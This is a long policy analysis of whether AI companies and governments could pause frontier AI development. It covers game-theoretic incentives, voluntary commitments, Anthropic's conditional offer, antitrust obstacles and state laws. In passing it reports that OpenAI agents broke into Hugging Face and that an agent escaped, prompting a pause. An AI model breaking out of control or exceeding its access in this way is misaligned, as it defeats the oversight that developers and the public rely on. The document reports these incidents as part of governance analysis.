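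Finke recommends a limit that would first last for a fixed period. After that, a new international organisation, which the countries would set up at the start, would specify what had to be true before development could safely continue. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built data centre took that long, so countries in the agreement would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The short notice might persuade a nervous government to sign, but it would also limit how long anyone could rely on that government's promise.

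The agreements reached so far are much more modest. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

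Amir recommends almost exactly these steps in place of a pause. He argues that a country benefits from keeping its own weapons under human control, and from having a way to prevent misunderstandings, whatever its rival does. That makes agreements on these steps easier to reach, but neither step limits how capable AI becomes.

The motives of American companies also arouse suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A Chinese official who reads the proposal as a business tactic will be reluctant to help.

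### How governments could lose the option

Waiting for better diplomacy is also risky. Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and judges how easily each could be reversed. He thinks a refusal of inspections is reversible, since leaders can change their minds, but that better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. By the time the political obstacles that sceptics emphasise disappear, a technical obstacle could therefore have become permanent.

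He adds that there may be no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that can develop dangerous successors by itself. He concludes that governments should act early. If used carelessly, that argument could justify almost any restriction, because a government can always claim that the last chance to act is approaching.

However, his immediate recommendations are fairly restrained. Governments would find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would pay for research on monitoring chips, make companies report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals. None of this would stop a training run. Some of it should appeal even to people who want to race, since a government that can locate its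 own chips can better keep them out of China.

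## Would companies keep a pause that no law requires?

An AI company that expects its rivals to keep training new models has a commercial reason to do the same, even if its managers would prefer everyone to stop. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if everyone took care, but each expects to do better by taking less care.

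In a paper written while they worked at OpenAI, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield imagined a race in which finishing first is worth more than finishing second. One company cuts its safety testing to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The companies may end up in much the same order as before, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they don't usually cut testing in this way. The paper attributes this to regulators, courts and customers, who have made unsafe medicines expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures looked weaker in AI, partly because few customers can judge how safe a model is.

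OpenAI seems to have been rushing before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Executives had called for faster testing of models, and the faster testing lacked proper security checks.

### A game between two companies

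Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause for a year or continue, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers in this invented example show how much each company values an outcome, counting its profits and anything else its managers care about.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

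If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing, because continuing gives it the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

More trust wouldn't help them. Askell and her colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, including confidence that the other side will cooperate, but here A gains 1 by continuing whether or not B pauses. The other four factors correspond to A's four payoffs in the table, and at least one of those has to change for pausing to become A's better choice.

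A penalty for continuing can make pausing the better choice for each company. With a penalty of 2, A gets 2 by continuing when B pauses, which is less than the 3 it gets by pausing. When B continues, A gets minus 1 by continuing, which is less than the 0 it gets by pausing. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because without a penalty A gains only 1 by continuing instead of pausing. Both companies now prefer to pause, so neither incurs the penalty. Customers or employees could in principle impose it, but they would have to do so reliably on every company that continued, and a government is much better placed to do that.

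The payoffs also depend on how dangerous a company thinks its own next model is. Valuing sole leadership at 4 makes sense for a company that expects to control what it builds. If A valued it at only 2, A would pause whenever it expected B to pause, even without a penalty. A would still continue if it expected B to continue, because it values both companies continuing at 1 and pausing alone at 0. Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop whatever their rivals do, would dispute that comparison too. He in effect claims that one company racing is less bad than two, even for the company that drops out.

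### Catching a cheat in time

Companies could also try to hold each other to a pause without a penalty. In a conditional pause, each company stops training until it catches the other training. Suppose A cheats from the first day, and B finds out and resumes after a fraction *d* of the period. A gets 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, so cheating yields 4*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 3*d*. Keeping the pause yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice if *d* is below two thirds.

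In a 12-month pause, B has to discover A's cheating within eight months, or two thirds of the period, for the pause to hold. A gets only 2.5 by cheating if discovery takes six months, but if it takes nine, A gets 3.25 and the pause fails. In a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted for its own research, B would have just over nine days. If inspectors need about the same time to uncover a breach however long the pause is, a long pause is easier to police than a short one. They would probably find a breach sooner if they already worked inside the company, which is a good argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

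But quick detection doesn't guarantee that anyone will pause. If A pauses but B never does, A gets 0 until it notices and 1 afterwards, so it would have done better to continue from the start. Both companies continuing is still an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

If cheating comes to light halfway through the pause, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A pauses, it gets 3 if B keeps the pause and 0.5 if B doesn't. If A continues, it gets 2.5 if B keeps the pause and 1 if B doesn't. Pausing is therefore better for A only if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep its word. If cheating comes to light after a quarter of the period, pausing is better if A thinks there is more than a one in six chance that B will keep its word. So companies that distrust each other can still pause together if they can detect cheating quickly.

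The game leaves out a good deal, perhaps most awkwardly the timing of cheating. If B needs six months to notice, A can keep a one-year pause for the first half and cheat for the second. A's payoff is then 3.5, and the pause ends before B can respond. Expecting this, B has a reason to resume a little earlier, which gives A a reason to resume earlier still. A pause with no fixed end date avoids this problem, but the companies then need another way to decide when to end it.

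Real companies also have more choices than pausing or continuing. Askell and her colleagues point out that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company can neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. A company might stop one large training run but keep improving its methods with smaller experiments, and its rivals could reasonably disagree about whether that was cheating. A false alarm could end a pause between two honest companies, so they would need to tolerate some ambiguous evidence, which would give a cheating company more time.

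A voluntary pause is harder to keep when more companies are involved. With six at the frontier, one that continues development can tempt the other five to resume, and developers abroad may never have joined. Close competition makes the pause even harder to keep, because a small lead is then enough to change which company comes first.

Some of the omissions make the game look too bleak. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats this year may find nobody willing to cooperate next year. Being first is also less valuable in many industries than people assume, because the second company can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. If that holds for AI, a company that pauses alone loses less than the table implies.

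Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that A's advantage disappears once B resumes. If a few months of secret work gave A a model that rapidly built better ones, B might never catch up, and A would keep most of its 4. The game would then be closer to a single round, with little chance to punish cheating later. The executives said in 2026 that they feared this kind of progress, so companies may find a voluntary pause hardest to keep when they most want one.

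### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic described the conditions under which it might join a pause. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's Anthropic Institute, proposed building systems that would let developers check whether others around the world had stopped. If such systems existed, Favaro and Clark wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

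Under the conditions Favaro and Clark set, several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop on the same terms. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

The offer to pause didn't include a trigger, an end point or a judge, so no rival could have accepted it as it stood. "We expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, not a promise. The conditions also required the labs to be in multiple countries, so a pause by every American company would not have met them, however well the companies verified it.

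The requirement for verification is reasonable. Favaro and Clark argue that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that a company that quietly carried on could take the lead. In the game, easy concealment raises *d* and a valuable lead raises the 4. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also says that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. This is compatible with Peter Barnett's point that satellites can spot large data centres, because an inspector who has found one still has to learn whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

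They are less persuasive about a pause by one company. They concede that a company could start one immediately, but say it would accomplish much less because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation they want. They leave out the effect on what rivals expect. A company that visibly stops gives the others some evidence that it would keep a joint pause, and if it can resume quickly, it gives up fairly little to provide that evidence. Geoffrey Irving's reversible pause would work in much this way. It might fail, but a failed attempt of a few weeks would set the company back far less than the 0 in the table implies, since that figure assumes a whole period of pausing alone.

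Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, proposed a simpler commitment in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but would give everyone else access to it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model for this research, and a third company could overtake it. The frontier would still advance, though perhaps more slowly, and power would be less concentrated. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement. He objected that Anthropic said it was worried and still used its top model for this research.

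Fortune (2026) also commented on the offer's timing, just before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. The timing is a weak reason to think the offer was insincere, but the offer is also weak proof of sincerity, because Anthropic gives up nothing until its rivals agree. The six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November is better evidence of what it will do, because the delay did not depend on rivals acting first.

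### How companies kept the promises of 2023

Seven companies made voluntary commitments about AI to the American government in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. The White House (2023) described these as steps that companies could take immediately while the Biden administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

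Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined those 15 companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on research into risks to society, for example, became four tests, including whether the company protected children. The researchers searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point for a test only if they found documents showing that the company had done what it promised.

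The average score was 53 percent, and scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The average score on this commitment was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about half. Weak protection would undermine a pause, because a company that stops training does little to slow a rival that can steal its latest model.

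A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. OpenAI might have done the same testing without the commitments, so a high score doesn't prove that they worked. Wang and her colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making such commitments, on what they did about each one and whether it changed their behaviour. Without these reports, outsiders can't tell whether the commitments made a difference.

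The scores probably make companies look more reliable than they would be in a pause. None of the eight commitments required a company to build less or slow down, so companies had relatively little to gain by breaking them, whereas a pause would put far more money at stake. On the other hand, some of the commitments were so vague that a company could have fallen short without knowing it. A promise not to start a training run is clear to both the company and the employees who would have to start it.

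The commitments had one advantage over government policy in that they lasted through a change of president. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' promises, partly because they required so little enforcement.

### What happened to promises to stop

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Its main rivals are now close behind or ahead of it, and it is still competing. Yet it is hard to show that OpenAI broke the promise, because OpenAI can decide which rivals share its values and how close they must be to building such AI.

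At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. They said they would define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the leading American developers published something in time. Musk's xAI produced a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

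A company that published a framework could choose its own threshold, run its own tests and decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Some frameworks also let a company adjust its commitments in response to what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. The companies were open about the incentive problem, but these clauses mean that the least careful developer can give the others a reason to weaken their commitments.

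In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was unusually strong because it didn't depend on what rivals did. A later version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was already creating a serious risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop. The new version separates what the company intends to do by itself from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones could set the pace.

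Four months later, Favaro and Clark made their conditional offer and warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic had therefore replaced a promise it could keep alone with an expectation that depended on several other companies. That was a rational response to competition, but it is also strong evidence against relying on unilateral promises, because Anthropic was founded by people who cared about safety, had made the promise voluntarily, and withdrew it as the models became more dangerous.

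OpenAI slowed down voluntarily twice in the summer of 2026, which the simplest version of the game predicts a company will never do. In August it slowed down Astra, one of its frontier models, although no law required it to and the heads of the leading companies had not yet endorsed a slower pace. In September it paused after an agent escaped.

A company with a known fault has more reason to pause, though, even if its rivals don't, because it could lose customers and face lawsuits after another escape. It also has a clear point at which to resume, when it believes it has fixed the fault. A pause to let safety research catch up has no such obvious end, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the company. OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that a company will stop briefly to deal with its own problem, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that all the companies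 were creating together.

### What companies promised the government in 2026

President Trump called off an executive order on AI testing in May but had signed another by early June. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that under the new order, companies can give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The agencies can't approve or block a release. A company can decline the review, or release the model even if the reviewers are alarmed. The order may give the government useful warning, but it does little to change what a company gains by continuing development.

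The companies promised more on 29 September, when the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the Accord is not an agreement about systems that surpass people.

The signatories agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to form a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also called the Accord a start.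 The Biden White House had presented its commitments as a stopgap while it worked on regulation, but Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the Accord.

The Accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the signatories agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

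These dates improve on the promises of 2023. An outsider can check fairly easily whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could say when a company had done enough to empower its trust and safety team. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and wait a year for the first report. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn little about the findings. None of the deadlines concerns the pace of development, so a company could meet them all without delaying any model.

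The Accord doesn't specify what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences even for a company that ignores the agreement. A late board meeting might not even count as a breach, since the companies promised only to aim for one. Under a standard definition of accountability, used in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), somebody must be able to observe what a company does, require it to explain itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. An auditor could help with observation, and a board committee perhaps with explanation, but the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to impose consequences.

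The government could still punish a company that embarrassed it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes an October warning from the task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies have already had reason to fear restrictions on their releases if they refuse the White House's requests. Such a threat may well work on a company that values its relationship with the president. But a company can't know in advance how large the penalty would be or whether its rivals would face the same one, and both matter in the game.

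Askell and her colleagues describe two older schemes that suggest why a definite sanction matters. The American nuclear industry's own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. People who study self-regulation generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

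The courts might provide a kind of penalty. If a model caused harm after its developer had missed the January date for minimum standards, the victim's lawyer could cite the missed date as evidence of carelessness. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might also be sued for deceiving its customers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act when people misuse AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the obvious agency to bring a deception case.

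## Can rival companies lawfully agree to pause?

Companies are more likely to keep a joint pause if they can inspect one another and punish anyone who cheats, but in the United States, agreeing on those terms could expose them to a lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and a promise among rivals to stop developing products may well qualify. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

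### What counts as an agreement

A company that pauses alone doesn't break Section 1, even if customers lose a product they wanted, because the offence is the agreement. A plaintiff has to show that at least two competitors reached an understanding, but they needn't have signed anything. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that prosecutors in a criminal case needn't prove that the companies acted on it.

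Companies may lawfully watch one another and behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit against telephone companies because the plaintiffs had described parallel behaviour but no facts suggesting an agreement. If Anthropic paused on Monday and Google paused on Tuesday after reading the news, that alone would not be illegal.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. A company therefore can't protect itself just by persuading federal officials not to sue.

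### Illegal in itself, or open to argument

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, mainly those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are automatically illegal (illegal *per se*). The plaintiff then only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it was reasonable.

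If the largest cement makers each agreed to close a kiln, buyers would have less cement and would probably pay more for it. An agreed pause in AI development would have a similar effect. Customers would wait longer for better models, and each company could keep selling its current one without worrying that a rival would soon make it obsolete. The companies could argue that they were limiting research, not sales, but a court might not see much difference.

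In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on televised football. It said restrictions on output are ordinarily illegal *per se* because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But it applied the rule of reason to the association, because colleges can't hold a football season without agreeing on some rules, and still ruled against it. AI companies would find it harder to claim this exception, because they already build models without needing to agree on rules.

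Even under the rule of reason, safety may not work as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges may consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is too dangerous for an industry, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

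Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never dealt with the companies. The scale of the harm is a real difference, but the point about who is harmed is weaker, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

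1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

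Suppose company A finds that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and stops work on it. Companies B and C then stop work on comparable models, although theirs haven't failed a test. A's decision raises no antitrust problem, but B's and C's might, depending on why they stopped.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways for rival companies to coordinate a pause. Under voluntary pausing, no company promises anything, and rivals stop only because the public expects them to. Felstead sees little legal risk there. Under a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract to commission outside tests, report failures and stop. Felstead considers the risk much higher in that case, because a court could treat the contract as simply an agreement to cut supply and find it illegal *per se*.

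Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if the auditor found a dangerous capability in that company's model or a rival's. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Rivals can also collude through a common partner. Courts found that five publishers had colluded on e-book prices through Apple.

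Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. These features are a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, a way of checking that they have stopped, and a consequence for defecting. A penalty for defecting would be especially useful evidence if the companies wrote it into a contract.

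Vagueness makes a promise legally safer but also less useful in practice. Anthropic's loosely worded offer in June 2026 was far from an agreement. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it is a borderline case. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which might create an unlawful agreement between the two companies.

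### A lawsuit built from public statements

On 18 September 2026, four consumers brought a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Scripps News reported that the people allegedly harmed include paid subscribers. The plaintiffs don't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake, and they won't need to if the court applies the *per se* rule.

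The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's September essay as the offer. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

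The executives' posts look like weak evidence of a conspiracy, since people can agree that slower is better without agreeing on a speed. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies because it confirms contact between them, although companies can discuss safety for weeks without limiting anyone's output. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to discourage public promises that might persuade rivals to slow down too.

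### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could say in advance what they would tolerate. In their 2000 guidelines, they presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose partners had a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Research collaborations qualified if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because they might create "safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, replied that the guidelines had never conferred immunity. They would have been little help with a frontier pause, because such a pause has to include nearly every frontier developer.

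On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaborations. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told them that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause is meant to do both, although the test is sensible for most joint projects. RAND and several other organisations asked for guidance specific to AI security. The agencies had issued none by August, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

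A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. The process often takes months, and the answer covers only the department's current intentions. Neither a review letter nor new guidelines would stop a consumer or a state from suing, and the agencies can't overrule the Supreme Court on whether safety is a defence.

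Guidance would therefore help most with work that is probably already legal, such as sharing incident reports. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But the companies' lawyers have been cautious. Just Security quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter Chinese copying of their models.

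### A narrow exemption

Congress could change the law itself. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sets out one option, which is to amend a statute that already protects joint research from the *per se* rule and from triple damages. Its protection excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, end after a limited time and remain open to review.

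Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate exemption with two House members on 23 July 2026. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. The bill would let companies share information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk.

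The bill would cover a pause over dangerous self-improvement more easily than a pause to give the public time to debate, which Amodei also wants. Advisers to the bill's sponsors argue in Just Security that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. They may be right, but the exclusive-purpose requirement could also cause problems for an honest company, because a pause that reduces danger will usually save money too.

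The bill's sponsors modelled it on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The agencies had published reassuring guidance in April 2014, but companies stayed nervous until Congress acted 20 months later. Delaying a product goes well beyond exchanging information, so the precedent supports only part of the bill. Protections of this kind can also expire. In November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the cyber law's protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). Senators had earlier tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the same bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

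An older statute might already let rival companies agree to pause. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help national defence, and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further research, and it could be used this way only if the president wanted a slowdown.

### Cover for a cartel

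Sacks had refused a waiver on the night the executives called for a slower pace, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was just as unsympathetic three days later. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out and protect the companies already in the market. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He had opposed withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may be more willing to issue guidance than to support an exemption.

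By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Suspicion of such an agreement is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. If three companies each spent $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid falling behind, a one-year pause could save each of them up to that amount while customers kept paying for the existing models. The companies would profit even if AI were perfectly safe, so outsiders couldn't tell from the agreement whether they feared a catastrophe or wanted the savings. To check on one another, the companies might also exchange training schedules and release dates, which would make ordinary collusion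 easier. An evaluator who told each company only whether the others had stopped would reduce that problem.

Government supervision would also help. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive information without government oversight risked violating Section 1. The July bill partly addresses this concern by requiring notice to the Justice Department, which could still ask a court to stop the conduct.

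Specialists mostly prefer guidance to a statutory exemption. Most respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, opposed an exemption. One recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the leading developers had already shown that their incentives wouldn't keep the public safe, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. The Chamber published only a handful of anonymous answers, so the survey is more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how many experts hold each view.

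### European law

An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Union, where the same companies sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a pause almost exactly. But companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

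In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient machines, partly because of the benefit to the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The washing-machine agreement, which AI companies would cite, is an imperfect precedent for a safety pause because the manufacturers gave up their worst products, while AI companies would be holding back their best. The EU's standing exemption for joint research is even less promising, because an official rationale for it, quoted by Felstead, includes "a quicker launch" of new products.

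### A law that orders the pause

Alaga and Schuett also considered a legal duty to pause, and Felstead thinks companies that obeyed one would not violate antitrust law. Section 1 stops competitors from replacing their separate decisions with a joint one. Under a statute, a company would stop because continuing was illegal, and it would have to stop even if its rivals refused. Compliance would not be a conspiracy because it would require no agreement with them. Inspections and penalties, which would be incriminating in a private contract, would be ordinary law enforcement.

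Getting several companies to pause together therefore probably requires the government to permit or order it. A law permitting a pause may be easier to pass, and the July bill already has sponsors from both parties, but each company would still have an incentive to cheat.

An informal request from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it would probably not protect companies that used it to agree on a slower pace. A statute protects companies only when they do what it requires. If Congress ordered a 60-day wait and three companies agreed to wait 90, they could face a lawsuit over the extra 30 days.

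## What a law could measure, limit and enforce

Anyone drafting a law to slow AI development must decide what has to stop, how inspectors would detect violations, and what would happen to a company that didn't comply. State legislators have mostly left those decisions to the companies. The table compares the state laws with the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties and largest fines | Dates | Power to stop a model |
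|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers. Up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours. Up to $1 million for a first violation | From January 2027 | None |
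| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | None |
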